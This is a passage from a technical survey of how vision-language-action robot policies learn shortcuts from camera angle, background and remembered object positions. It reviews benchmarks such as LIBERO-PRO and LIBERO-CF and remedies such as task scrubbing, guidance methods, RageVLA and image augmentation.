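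They tested the method in LIBERO, with the largest viewpoint difference, and in a second simulator, RoboTwin. In RoboTwin, a two-armed robot had to put a cube on a mat to its left or right, and the background was brown for one task and white for the other. SmolVLA-VLM is SmolVLA with an action expert that was not pretrained on robot data. Each cell gives the average percentage over three training runs, before and after scrubbing.

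| Model | LIBERO: success, swapped | LIBERO: shortcut rate | LIBERO: success, familiar | RoboTwin: success, swapped | RoboTwin: shortcut rate | RoboTwin: success, familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10 → 73 | 0 → 0 | 62 → 74 | 5 → 86 | 0 → 0 | 98 → 95 |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 4 → 64 | 45 → 0 | 37 → 66 | 0 → 83 | 100 → 0 | 90 → 89 |
| SmolVLA-VLM | 4 → 64 | 17 → 0 | 34 → 66 | 0 → 45 | 100 → 0 | 95 → 50 |
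| MiniVLA | 0 → 26 | 100 → 0 | 50 → 44 | – | – | – |
| π0 | 0 → 48 | 99 → 0 | 70 → 69 | 0 → 62 | 100 → 0 | 94 → 85 |
| π0.5 | 0 → 28 | 100 → 28 | 66 → 45 | 0 → 39 | 100 → 39 | 97 → 57 |

The method worked least well on π0.5. In LIBERO, one of its three runs kept a shortcut rate of about 90%, and in both simulators π0.5 became considerably worse at the familiar pairings. The SmolVLA models improved in LIBERO even on the familiar pairings, but the scrubbing may not be the only cause. SmolVLA normally keeps its image-processing part fixed, so Gerigk and colleagues added a small trainable layer for the scrubbing to act on. They do not say whether the unscrubbed versions also had this layer.

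They also chose w separately for each model and simulator, picking the value that worked best on the swapped pairings in a single run. This makes the simulated results somewhat optimistic, and engineers who do not know which cue to swap could not do the same. Gerigk and colleagues say that choosing w from familiar situations alone is an unsolved problem.

The real-robot results are less open to this objection, because they reuse the values of w from LIBERO. A two-armed robot had to put a cup on a left or right target. In the demonstrations, purple cups went left and green cups went right. A second version added a blue towel in the background whenever the cup was purple. With colour and towel swapped, scrubbing took SmolVLA-V1 from doing the wrong task in every trial to doing the right one in every trial, and raised SmolVLA's success rate from 47.5% to 92.5%. Colour alone misled the policies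 much less, but scrubbing still raised success from 77.5% to 95% for SmolVLA and from 57.5% to 87.5% for SmolVLA-V1. Each figure comes from a single trained policy, and training runs can differ a lot, as they did in simulation. The researchers did not try π0 or π0.5 on the real robot.

Gerigk and colleagues tried a more direct approach, penalising the action tokens for paying attention to the image, but it worked less well. They tracked the effect with language share, which compares how far the final action tokens move when the instruction changes with how far they move when the visual cue changes. If the instruction moves them 3 units towards the other task and the cue moves them 1 unit, the language share is 75%. The penalty raised it above 90% in every model, but π0 still took the shortcut in 68% of swapped trials in LIBERO and π0.5 in 79%. A high language share on the first frame therefore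 doesn't guarantee that the robot will follow the instruction.

### Is the data or the model to blame?

Gerigk and colleagues argue that shortcut learning should not be treated as a property of the dataset alone. Their results support this for the fine-tuning data, since models trained on identical demonstrations had shortcut rates from 0% to 100%. But the models also differed in their pretraining. SmolVLA and SmolVLA-VLM have the same architecture and backbone, and only SmolVLA's action expert was pretrained on other robot data. In RoboTwin, before scrubbing, SmolVLA's shortcut rate was 0% and SmolVLA-VLM's was 100%, a difference that comes from the earlier data and not from the architecture. Different backbones were also pretrained on different images and text, so replacing one changes more than the network's design.

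The effect of the backbone is harder to isolate. SmolVLA-V1 probably also began with an untrained action expert, which would make SmolVLA-VLM the fairest model to compare it with. In LIBERO their shortcut rates were 45% and 17%, but both varied so much between runs that the difference could be chance. In RoboTwin both were 100%. The PaliGemma and Qwen versions are better evidence that the backbone matters.

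Earlier training does not always prevent a policy from learning to choose its task by viewpoint or background. Xing and colleagues cite π0.5 as a model whose developers largely avoided OXE and used carefully controlled data, and they take its strong performance as support for their account. But Gerigk and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on a few hundred demonstrations of two tasks, each with its own viewpoint or background. When they swapped the viewpoints or backgrounds, the policy followed them instead of the instruction in every trial.

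The correlation in the data makes the shortcut possible, and the model's structure and earlier training affect whether it learns the shortcut. The evidence more directly supports changing the data than changing the model. Adding the third object raised π0's success rate on a real arm from 20% to 75%, while in the simulated LIBERO and RoboTwin comparisons, no model exceeded 10% on the swapped pairings without scrubbing. These figures come from different tasks, so they cannot be compared precisely. Nobody has yet tested bridge data and task scrubbing on the same robot, or together.

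The two remedies also require different knowledge. To add a third object seen from both cameras, engineers must suspect that the camera angle is the problem. Task scrubbing acts on anything in the image that identifies the task, including cues nobody has noticed, but it needs a task label for every demonstration. It could also discourage the model from using objects it needs to see. Images of two tasks on the same table need not differ much. But in a collection like OXE, drawer tasks show a drawer and kettle tasks show a kettle, so a classifier could identify the task from either object. Gerigk and colleagues tested only pairs of tasks, so it is unclear how well a scrubbed policy would still find the drawer.

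Neither study explains in detail why the three policies picked up the coke can. Xing and colleagues showed that fragmented data can cause this kind of failure, but they did not identify which feature of the scene was responsible. It could have been the camera angle, the table, the robot's own arm or several of these together.

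## Robot arms that reach for where the object used to be

In a robot's training data, a task can be correlated with its object's position, just as it can be with a camera angle. LIBERO, the simulator that Xing and colleagues and Gerigk and colleagues used to train robot arms, comes with 50 human demonstrations of each task, all in nearly the same layout. If a soup can is in the same spot every time, a policy can pick it up by moving to that spot, without having to find the can in the image.

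### What standard LIBERO scores leave out

The standard LIBERO test repeats the training tasks with barely visible shifts in the objects' positions, and many VLAs succeed in more than 90% of trials. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) tested three VLAs (OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5) with larger changes to the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task or the surroundings. Success fell almost to zero when the objects had moved or the task had changed, though in one group of tasks, LIBERO-Goal, π0.5 succeeded in 38% of trials with moved objects, while OpenVLA and π0 failed in all of them.

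Individual trials suggest that the arms were repeating memorised movements. When told to put the salad dressing in a basket, a model grasped a can of alphabet soup that the researchers had put in the bottle's place. When they left the spot empty, the arm still went there and grasped at the air. It made nearly the same movement when the instruction was a string of random letters.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar dependence on position in a larger set of models. For five of them, adding distracting objects barely lowered success, but moving the target lowered it sharply. When the researchers asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the arms tended to carry out the old task. In the LIBERO-Object tasks, which involve putting groceries in a basket, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well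 with a blank instruction as with the real one.

Published LIBERO-PRO scores for changed tasks may exaggerate the failure. Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, point out that the benchmark's software takes the instruction from a file name, which stays the same when the task changes. With the usual test scripts, a policy therefore receives the old instruction but is scored on the new task. Singh and Kanjilal could not determine which instruction each published score used. They cite an independent test, posted in an online discussion, in which π0.5 succeeded on 4% of changed tasks with the old instruction and 26% with the new one. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* gives a similar figure, 29.6%, for three of the four groups of LIBERO tasks. π0.5 still fails at most changed tasks, but less often than its leaderboard score of about 1% implies. This problem does not affect the scores for moved objects,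 because their instructions stay the same.

### Following the scene or following the instruction

An arm that does the wrong task may be ignoring the instruction, or it may be responding to it in the wrong way. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) first tested three VLAs with no instruction. OpenVLA-OFT still completed 69.1% of standard LIBERO tasks, π0.5 51.7% and π0 18.5%. But on LIBERO-Goal, where all the tasks share one scene and the image doesn't show which task the user wants, even the best of the three completed only 10.2%.

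Fang and colleagues then built a benchmark called LIBERO-CF. Its 50 tasks use LIBERO's scenes but require something the policy had rarely or never done there in training. The table shows how often each model touched the requested object, completed the requested task, or did the scene's original task instead.

| Percentage of trials | Touched requested object | Completed requested task | Touched original object | Completed original task |
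|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 0.4 | 83.6 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 9.6 | 63.0 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 13.2 | 65.6 | 60.9 |

For some of these tasks, the researchers also removed the object from the original task. Average success rose from 20% to 40% with the same instructions, which suggests that the familiar object had drawn the arms away from the requested one.

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* records where the gripper first closes in tests of six vision-language-action models. In its "Position" test, the researchers swap the positions of the requested object and another object without changing the instruction. An arm that reaches for the old position may have recognised the scene and repeated the task it associates with that scene, or it may have recognised the word "soup" in the instruction and gone to where the soup usually stood. The test cannot distinguish these explanations,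 because both lead to the same spot.

In their "Task-paired" test, the researchers leave the scene as it was in training and ask for another object in it. Suppose the scene comes from the butter task and the instruction asks for soup. The arm now has three plausible destinations:

- the butter, if the policy repeats the task that belongs to the scene (a scene shortcut)
- the place where the soup stood in the soup demonstrations, where something else now stands, if the policy goes by the remembered location of the named object (an instruction shortcut)
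- the soup itself, if the policy finds the object in the image.

| Model | Trials | Scene's original target | Requested object's old place | Requested object | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

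OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA mostly acted on the scene rather than the instruction. The three π models responded to the instruction, but nearly always by going to a location memorized from training. In the Position test, π0.5 reached the moved object in 42 of 200 trials. The other five models never reached it, and went to its old location in 796 of 800 trials.

These results seem to conflict with LIBERO-CF, where π0 and π0.5 mostly did the scene's original task. This may be partly because LIBERO-Object puts each task's target in one of only two places. When two tasks share a place, both shortcuts lead to the same object, and LIBERO-CF would count either as doing the original task. The Task-paired test uses only scenes where the two places differ. Many LIBERO-CF instructions also name objects that were never targets in training, so the policy hasn't learned a place to reach for.

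*MANIPSCOPE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found further evidence of memorized positions in two policies trained on LIBERO. When the researchers changed the instruction, both policies followed it in at least 99% of trials if the choice was between the two trained positions. When the objects were elsewhere, one policy followed the new instruction in 49 of 400 trials and the other in none.

### The network locates the object, but the arm goes elsewhere

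*Seeing Is Not Reaching* next checked whether the networks had located the moved object. It measured the attention from the object's name in the instruction to each patch of the image. In π0.5, moving a wine bottle raised the share of this attention on the bottle's new position from 0% to 30%. Across nine moved objects, π0.5's attention to the named object was 6.4 times the average for the image. For π0, π0-FAST, SmolVLA and OpenVLA-OFT, the figure was between 0.8 and 1.5.

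All three π models started from the same vision-language model, PaliGemma. In PaliGemma, attention from the object's name does follow the object. π0 and π0-FAST had lost this pattern by the end of their general robot training, before fine-tuning on LIBERO.

In π0.5, the instruction can affect the movement through the image patches, which take in information from the instruction and pass it to the action tokens. The paper calls this the grounding pathway. The action tokens can also read the instruction directly. The researchers blocked each pathway in turn and repeated the Position test. In two of the five tasks, the moved object stood where another task's target used to be. They did not count reaches to the object in those tasks, because the arm could have been repeating a movement learned for the other task.

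| π0.5, 200 trials each | Reached moved object | Closed at old place | Completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Grounding pathway blocked | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct pathway blocked | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both blocked | 4 | 86 | 8 |

There can be more completed tasks than reaches because the researchers did not count a reach in every trial where the task was completed. In some trials, the grounding pathway was evidently guiding the arm to the moved object while the direct pathway interfered. This conflict does not show up in ordinary tests because both pathways lead to the object when it is in its usual place. In the original layout, π0.5 reached the object in 199 of 200 trials with the direct pathway blocked.

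The researchers gave the two pathways different instructions to find out what the direct pathway carries. In one orange juice experiment, the image patches received no instruction and the action tokens received an instruction for a second object. The gripper closed where that object had been during training in all 50 trials, compared with 30 when the action tokens received no instruction.

Blocking either pathway did not help π0 find the moved object. Two robots can therefore reach for an object's old position because of different faults. π0 shows no sign of connecting the object's name with its new position, whereas π0.5 often connects them but still moves to the remembered position.

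The two pathways are not completely separate. The instruction tokens already contain information from the image when the action tokens attend to them, and the image alone may also cause the arm to reach toward a familiar place.

### Correcting the movement as the robot runs

Fang and colleagues try to make the instruction count for more without changing the VLA. Their method, counterfactual action guidance (CAG), computes each movement once with the instruction and once from the image alone, then exaggerates the difference:

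a_CAG = a_image + ω(a_instructed − a_image)

With ω = 1, the robot makes its ordinary movement. Suppose the image alone would send the hand 10 cm to the left, towards a familiar object, and the instruction reduces this to 2 cm, a shift of 8 cm to the right. With ω = 1.5, the shift becomes 12 cm, so the hand moves 2 cm to the right, towards the requested object. If ω is too large, the movements become inaccurate.

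The simpler version of CAG gets the image-only movement by giving the same VLA a blank instruction. The other version uses a second model trained without instructions. On LIBERO-CF, π0.5 alone succeeded 13.2% of the time and completed the old task 60.9% of the time. Those rates changed to 16.8% and 43.5% with the blank instruction, and to 21.7% and 36.2% with the second model.

The researchers also tried randomly omitting instructions during training, a common way to prepare image generators for this kind of guidance. The resulting policy relied even more on the image. In one group of tasks, it touched the requested object in 9.5% of trials, compared with 39.3% for the original π0.5.

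Fang and colleagues tested the two-model version on a real Franka arm. In each scene, they fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one task and at most one of each alternative. CAG raised the success rate by an average of 17.2 percentage points. In one scene, the alternatives were to pick up a cube or a small basketball, and the fine-tuning data included neither object. Even without CAG, π0.5 succeeded in five of ten trials with the cube, and in four of the five failures it followed the familiar task instead.

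CAG strengthens everything the instruction contributes, including any pull towards a remembered place. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* proposes pathway-separated guidance (PSG), which treats the two pathways differently. π0.5 generates a movement by starting with random numbers and adjusting them in ten steps. At each step, PSG replaces the adjustment v with

ṽ = v + a·v_g − b·v_d

Here v_g is the part of v that disappears when the main camera's image patches cannot attend to the object names in the instruction, and v_d is the part that disappears when the action tokens cannot attend directly to the instruction. The researchers set a to 5 and b to 1, which strengthens the grounding pathway and removes the direct pathway's contribution.

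Suppose the requested object has moved from the left to the right. With no instruction, the hand would go straight ahead. The grounding pathway adds 1 unit to the right and the direct pathway adds 3 units to the left, so the hand moves 2 units to the left. Assuming the contributions add up, CAG with ω = 1.5 increases the leftward movement to 3 units. PSG cancels the direct pathway's 3 units to the left and adds 5 units to the existing 1 unit to the right, so the hand moves 6 units to the right.

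π0.5 reached the moved can of alphabet soup in 21 of 50 trials on its own, in 5 with CAG and in 42 with PSG. In most of the CAG trials, the gripper first closed on the butter, which was where the soup had been.

The table compares the methods on π0.5. Its LIBERO-CF figures differ from those of Fang and colleagues because they cover three of the benchmark's four task groups and count a reach only if the gripper first closes on the requested object.

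| Percentage of trials | Moved groceries: reached | Moved groceries: completed | LIBERO-CF: reached | LIBERO-CF: completed | Standard LIBERO: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 22.0 | 16.6 | 17.7 | 12.3 | 96.7 |
| CAG, blank instruction | 26.6 | 16.4 | 24.7 | 17.9 | 87.7 |
| CAG, second model | – | – | 30.7 | 19.0 | – |
| PSG | 52.6 | 40.8 | 30.9 | 18.2 | 95.2 |

PSG has a large advantage for moved groceries, but on LIBERO-CF it does about as well as CAG with a second model. Its gains vary greatly between objects. With PSG, π0.5 reached for the milk in 46 of 50 trials, up from 0, but it still never reached the salad dressing, the barbecue sauce or the ketchup. For the barbecue sauce, attention from the object's name was not much stronger on the right object than on others, so PSG had no useful signal to strengthen.

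How far the object has moved also matters. When researchers had moved objects more than 30 cm in LIBERO-Goal scenes, PSG raised the reach rate from 24% to 50%. The rate was 81% when they replaced v_g with a push in the object's true direction.

The researchers tuned a and b on some of the episodes they later used to test the method. On the moved-grocery episodes that shared neither a task nor a starting arrangement with the tuning episodes, reaches still rose from 18.2% to 42.5%.

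### Moving every object during training

Guidance can only strengthen abilities that the network already has. Singh and Kanjilal instead trained a new policy, RageVLA, on data in which objects have no usual place. Their program divides each human demonstration into phases, such as approaching a bowl and grasping it, and records how the gripper moved relative to the object. It then puts the object at a new position and angle and applies the same relative movement. For example, if the gripper originally came down on the bowl's rim from 10 cm above, it does the same at the bowl's new position.

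The program also moves furniture such as cabinets, transfers tasks to other rooms and tables, and varies the wording of instructions. It replays every new recording in the simulator and keeps those in which the task succeeds. This produced 132,610 training runs from the original demonstrations.

A separate vision network gives RageVLA's policy a list of the objects in view and their positions. The policy also receives the whole image, whereas some other methods mask parts of the image to direct a policy's attention.

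RageVLA succeeded in 59% of trials on LIBERO-PRO's tests with moved objects, compared with 21% for π0.5 on the public leaderboard. On changed tasks it succeeded in 52%, compared with 26% for π0.5 in the independent test with the new instruction. In LIBERO-Goal, however, RageVLA did slightly worse than π0.5 with both moved objects and changed tasks. RageVLA completed 96% of the standard LIBERO tasks.

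Singh and Kanjilal also tested both policies on groceries moved by set distances. With the groceries moved 28 cm along one side of the table, RageVLA succeeded in 86.5% of trials and π0.5 in 10.5%. With the groceries moved the same distance along the other side, RageVLA succeeded in 49.5% and π0.5 in 7%.

To check whether RageVLA was acting on the listed positions, Singh and Kanjilal listed each object at another's position while leaving the camera images unchanged. In the original layouts, where a memorised movement would still have worked, success fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. This shows that the listed positions determine where the arm goes, so a vision network that confuses two objects could send the arm to the wrong one. When they removed the list, success stayed at 96.5% in the original layouts and fell to 69% when objects had swapped places, so the policy can partly compensate using its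 other inputs.

Singh and Kanjilal did not test the rearranged data and the object list separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The π0.5 model in their comparison had trained only on LIBERO's original demonstrations. The vision network recognises only LIBERO's objects. It learned from the simulator's labels, so a real robot would need another source of labels.

The methods place different demands on engineers before and during use:

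| Method | Extra training | Needed while the robot runs |
|---|---|---|
| CAG, blank instruction | None | A second calculation without the instruction, for 1.6 times the computing time |
| CAG, second model | A model without instructions | Both models, for 1.7 times the computing time and 1.9 times the memory |
| PSG | None | Control over the network's attention and extra calculations, for about 1.5 times the computing time |
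| RageVLA | A new policy and parts of its vision network | Object positions from the vision network, which relies on a calibrated camera |

### Grasping the wrong object

Li and colleagues studied a related failure, in which the robot picks up the wrong object from several on the table. They tested twelve policies trained on demonstrations from RoboTwin 2.0, a simulator with two-armed robots, in new scenes with similar objects and skills. In eleven of the scenes, the robot had to choose which object to pick up. In 84.6% of the failures in those scenes, it moved a wrong object by more than 5 cm. Some of these could have been accidental knocks, so the researchers repeated 2,400 trials and recorded the gripper. In 83% of the failed trials, the robot had grasped a wrong object.

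They then replayed identical starting scenes with a different instruction for each candidate object. With two blocks, a robot that always takes the red one succeeds in half of the trials but never follows both instructions, while a robot that chooses at random follows both in a quarter of the scenes. Across ten scenes with varying numbers of candidates, a robot choosing at random would follow every instruction 16% of the time. Ten of the policies followed every instruction in only 3.9% of 1,000 starting scenes, and in 68% they moved the same object whatever the instruction. The researchers left out the other two policies because one receives task names instead of instructions and the other almost never completed its training tasks.

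An ordinary success rate can therefore depend on which object the researchers ask for. The policies succeeded 77.0% of the time in a scene where they were asked for the smaller block, which they preferred, but only 1.2% of the time in a scene where they were asked for the block on the plate, which was not the one they preferred.

The policies showed the same preferences in the training scenes, so the new scenes were not the only cause. When Li and colleagues asked for the blue block in the training scenes, five of six policies never moved it first in 100 trials, while π0.5 did so in 15 of 20. The preferred block was the one that the demonstrations handle first. Each of these training tasks has a single fixed goal, so a policy could learn it without using the instruction to choose between blocks. But such training does not always produce the failure. LingBot-VA followed every colour instruction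 in all 10 starting scenes and π0.5 did so in 6 of 10, though both reportedly trained on the same demonstrations as other policies in the study.

One of the policies, Motus, also generates a video predicting what will happen. In all 77 readable predictions, the arm in the video approached the same object that the real arm later touched, but in 46 that was the wrong object. So a prediction that matches the robot's behaviour does not show that the robot is following the instruction.

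Li and colleagues also tested general-purpose models that control the simulated robot through software tools. A GPT-6 agent followed every instruction in 44 of 50 starting scenes, but it used a different interface from the policies, so the results are not directly comparable. A policy called DM0.5 followed every instruction in none of ten starting scenes on its own. When an agent chose the target and DM0.5 carried out the movement, this rose to 7, 6 and 3 of ten in three different settings.

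### A wrong goal or a memorised movement?

Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires that a system does a different task well and could have done the intended one. OpenVLA-OFT meets the first requirement on LIBERO-CF, where it completed the scene's original task in 78.6% of trials. The evidence for the second is weaker, since it completed only 14.4% of the requested tasks even after the researchers removed the familiar object from one group of scenes. π0.5 is a stronger case because its success rate in the same scenes rose from 24.4% to 54.4% after the removal.

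The ManipScope policies also had most of the skills they needed. Nine of the ten policies succeeded in at least 70% of trials on at least nine of ten related training tasks. Many of their failures therefore look like goal misgeneralization, with a skilled robot acting on the wrong object. But Li and colleagues note that choosing the wrong object does not show whether the policy ignored the instruction or misperceived the objects.

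Arms that return to an object's old place are harder to classify. If another object is there and the robot puts it in the basket, the robot has competently done a different task. If the place is empty and the gripper closes on air, the result looks more like a capability failure. The same policy could produce either outcome, depending on what the tester leaves in the old place. PSG more than doubled π0.5's success with moved groceries without further training, so π0.5 evidently had abilities it was not using. Blocking the pathways in π0 gave no sign of similar unused abilities.

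Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralization requires a policy to behave more like an agent heading for a goal than a device with fixed reactions. A robot arm that starts from the same pose and repeats the same path gives much less evidence of a goal than their mouse did in new mazes. Fei and colleagues got more informative results by changing the arm's starting pose, which reduced success from 97.1% to 37.2% for OpenVLA-OFT and from 94.2% to 6.6% for π0. A policy pursuing a fixed destination should have been able to adjust its route, so these models may have learned a particular movement more than a place to reach.

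## New table textures, backgrounds and lighting

A robot arm can fail when only the look of a scene changes, even if every object is in its usual place. Researchers had seen robots fail in new kitchens, but a new kitchen changes several things at once, so a failure at an unfamiliar counter could be due to the counter's pattern or its height. Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023) measured such changes separately in *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*.

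### One change at a time

Their robot had an arm on a wheeled base and cameras in its head. Its policy, built on the RT-1 network, had learned from more than 115,000 human demonstrations. In the tests, the robot had to pick up a named object, such as a Pepsi can, from the top of a cabinet. The researchers covered the cabinet top or the wall behind it with patterned paper, shone coloured lights on the scene, replaced the surrounding objects, or turned the robot's head. They ran 12 trials with each new setting.

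| What changed | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.7 |
| Background | 88.9 |
| Lighting | 83.3 |
| Surrounding objects | 80.6 |
| Table texture | 52.8 |
| Camera direction | 45.8 |

The same patterned paper did little harm on the wall but a lot on the table, perhaps because the table surrounds the object the robot has to find. The camera result is less surprising, since the robot's head had pointed the same way in every demonstration.

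This ranking partly reflects the training data. Xie and colleagues also built a simulator called Factor World, where new backgrounds reduced success more than new lighting or new surrounding objects did. They suggest that new backgrounds affected the real robot less because its demonstrations already included many backgrounds. When they increased the number of simulated training environments from 5 to 100, the largest drop in success from any one change shrank from 40 percentage points to less than 10.

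Two changes together usually did no more harm than the more harmful one alone, so engineers can learn a lot without testing every combination. The real robot succeeded in 55.6% of trials with a new table texture and a new background, and in 50.0% with a new table texture and new surrounding objects. In the simulator, 16 of the 21 possible pairs gave a success rate within 6% of the rate for the more harmful change alone.

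Demonstrations of other tasks also helped. Only 35.2% of the recordings came from the setting used in the tests, and the rest showed tasks such as opening a fridge. A policy trained without the rest did about as well in the familiar scene but much worse when something changed. Xie and colleagues then compared policies trained on two datasets of equal size, one from the test setting alone and one mixed. The policies performed similarly under most changes, although the mixed dataset contained far fewer examples of picking things up. With new surrounding objects, however, the policy trained on the mixed data succeeded in 44.4% of trials, compared with 75.0% for the policy trained only on the test setting.

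### Cropping and recolouring

The policy in the table had already trained with two common kinds of image augmentation. In Factor World, similar methods worked as follows:

1. The program takes a recorded image, 84 pixels wide and 84 high, together with the expert's action.
2. It adds a border of four pixels and cuts out a random 84-by-84 window, which shifts the scene by up to four pixels in each direction.
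3. In some images, it randomly changes the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue.
4. It trains the policy to predict the original action from the altered image.

Cropping weakens the link between the action and an object's exact place in the frame. The object has to stay in view, and the shift must not change which movement is correct. If a 70 cm table filled the width of the image, a four-pixel shift would be about 3 cm, enough to miss a small block. The recorded movement is still correct because the gripper and the block shift together, so the distance between them stays the same. A policy that ignores the gripper and reaches for a fixed point in the frame would make errors.

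Recolouring weakens the link between the action and particular shades. It assumes that the right action does not depend on the colours it changes.

On the real robot, cropping helped most with new camera directions and new table textures. The texture result surprised Xie and colleagues because cropping doesn't change textures. Recolouring also helped with new table textures, but even with both methods, the robot failed in about half of the trials with a new table texture or camera direction. In the simulator, starting from image networks pretrained on other data (R3M and CLIP) still left a large gap for many of the changes.

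### Repainting the table and the background

Recolouring cannot turn a wooden table into a marble one or put a kitchen behind it. Chen, Kiami and colleagues (2023), in *GenAug*, used an image generator to do this. They recorded as few as ten demonstrations in one simple scene and marked the outlines of the object to pick up and the place to put it. Their program then made several kinds of change:

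- To change an object's appearance, it kept the outline and asked the generator for a random colour and material, such as red glass.
- To replace the object with another kind, it drew a three-dimensional model at the same spot and had the generator paint it.
- To add clutter, it drew other models on the table and removed any that overlapped the object or its destination.
- To change the surroundings, it kept all the objects and repainted everything else.

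The recorded action stayed the same throughout. This breaks the link between the action and the look of the scene, but the action remains correct only if the object and its destination stay in roughly the same positions and nothing new gets in the way. Chen and colleagues' setup made these conditions easier to meet because the arm picked things up from above with a suction cup. A basket and a bucket in the same place can share a pick-up point, whereas a gripper with fingers might need a different angle or width for each. The overlap test covers only the start and end of the movement, so it would not catch an obstacle between them.

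Chen and colleagues report a 40% improvement in generalization to new scenes and objects on a real robot. The generator cannot produce new movements, so the method teaches the robot to repeat the same ones in more surroundings.

*Scaling Robot Learning with Semantically Imagined Experience* (Yu, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) automated more of the work with a system called ROSIE. For example, if a recording shows a robot putting a Coke can into an empty drawer, a language model proposes adding another can. An object detector finds the drawer, the arm and the held can in each image, and the program subtracts the arm and the held can from the drawer's outline. An image generator then paints the new can in the remaining area.

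ROSIE can also change the task shown in a recording. It repainted a green chip bag in the robot's grip as a blue cloth and changed the instruction from picking up the bag to picking up the cloth. Without the new instruction, the recording would have taught the robot to pick up a cloth when asked for a chip bag. But the hand still moves as it did for the bag, so the recording is useful only if the same grasp works on cloth.

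The researchers fine-tuned a policy on equal parts original and altered recordings. After training on images with sinks painted into them, the robot could put objects into a real metal sink, which none of the original recordings had shown.

The new scenery also has to be independent of the task. Always painting marble tables into one task's images and wooden tables into another's would make the table a new spurious cue. Camera viewpoint became such a cue for Xing and colleagues' policy when each task had its own viewpoint.

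### Recombining parts of different recordings

Another approach builds new scenes by combining parts of existing recordings. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (2020) developed it for reinforcement learning. If two parts of a scene do not affect each other, a program can take each from a different recording.

This could help the coffee robot whose cup always stands next to a bowl. Suppose the cup was at 20 cm and the bowl at 30 cm on Monday, and the cup was at 50 cm and the bowl at 60 cm on Tuesday. The program combines Monday's cup and arm movement with Tuesday's bowl, so in the new recording the hand goes to the cup at 20 cm while the bowl is at 60 cm. A policy that reaches 10 cm to the left of the bowl would go to 50 cm and miss the cup by 30 cm.

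Drawing the cup and bowl positions from separate recordings makes them independent. Fifty recordings give 2,500 combinations of positions, 2,450 of them new.

An object can be added from another recording only if it doesn't affect how the arm should move. If a bowl from one recording stood in the path of the arm from another, the combined recording would show the arm passing through the bowl. *RoCoDA* (2024) therefore divides a task into phases and works out which objects affect one another in each phase. It takes those objects from one demonstration and the others from the same phase of a different demonstration. While the robot is pouring coffee, for example, the pot and the cup must come from the same recording, but the bowl can come from another.

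*Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2024) applies recombination to simulated robot tasks with several objects, including one with four cubes. Demonstrations cannot cover every arrangement of the cubes, so policies often learn accidental patterns. The paper reports better performance in unseen arrangements without further practice or a learned simulator.

*Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* points out that visual augmentation is a special case of recombination. Repainting a background, for example, assumes that the background never affects anything else. Recombining objects needs more care, because two objects may be independent at one moment and touching at the next.

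### How much generated data to add

Tong and colleagues studied how many generated recordings to mix with real ones. Their generator edits the first frame from one camera, for instance to make it look like dusk, then produces matching video for all the robot's cameras. It follows the edges in the original video so that the movements still fit the recorded actions.

They trained π0 on 200 real recordings plus different amounts of generated video and measured how well it predicted the recorded actions of a two-armed robot folding clothes. The robustness score in the table rises when errors in changed scenes fall and drops when errors in familiar scenes rise.

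| Generated data per unit of real data | Signal-to-noise ratio | Error, familiar scenes | Error, changed scenes | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.142 | 0.0021 | 0.0700 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.217 | 0.0036 | 0.0010 | 56.4 |
| 2 | 0.164 | 0.0034 | 0.0010 | 60.3 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.0037 | 0.0242 | 36.6 |
| 4 | 0.059 | 0.0037 | 0.0015 | 53.9 |
| 5 | 0.145 | 0.0048 | 0.0018 | 41.5 |

Adding an equal amount of generated data cut the error in changed scenes by a factor of 70, but raised the error in familiar scenes by about 70%. Adding more brought little further benefit. Tong and colleagues attribute the poor result at a ratio of three to one to the generated data overwhelming the useful signal. But performance mostly recovered at four to one, and they give only one result for each ratio, so the dip could be chance variation in a single training run.

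Each run took about 50 hours on eight processors, so they looked for a way to choose the data ratio beforehand. A pretrained network turns the images into lists of numbers, and the program finds the direction in which these lists vary most. The signal-to-noise ratio is the size of their average along that direction divided by their standard deviation. This measure was highest at a data ratio of one to one, close to the best result, and lowest at the dip. However, it was almost the same with no generated data as at five to one, even though the robustness score was 0 with no generated data and 41.5 at five to one.

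The researchers then tested policies trained on the one-to-one mixture on real robots, with 20 trials per condition. When π0 had to pick up a toy, adding the generated data raised success from 5% to 85% with a new background, from 35% to 70% with new lighting, and from 40% to 70% in the familiar scene. The comparison was with policies trained only on real data, so it shows that the generated video helped, but not whether a different ratio would have worked as well.

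Generated video can also introduce problems of its own. Tong and colleagues warn that visual artefacts and impossible movements could become new spurious cues.

### Losing the red block

Augmentation can also teach a policy to ignore something it needs. Suppose a red block and a blue block of the same shape are on a table, and the instruction is "pick up the red block". In the recording, the arm goes to the red one. The program then shifts every hue in the image around the colour wheel, where red is at 0°, green at 120° and blue at 240°, but leaves the instruction and the action unchanged.

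| Hue shift | The block the arm goes to looks | The other block looks | Going to the red-looking block is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | red | blue | right |
| 120° | green | red | wrong |
| 240° | blue | green | impossible |

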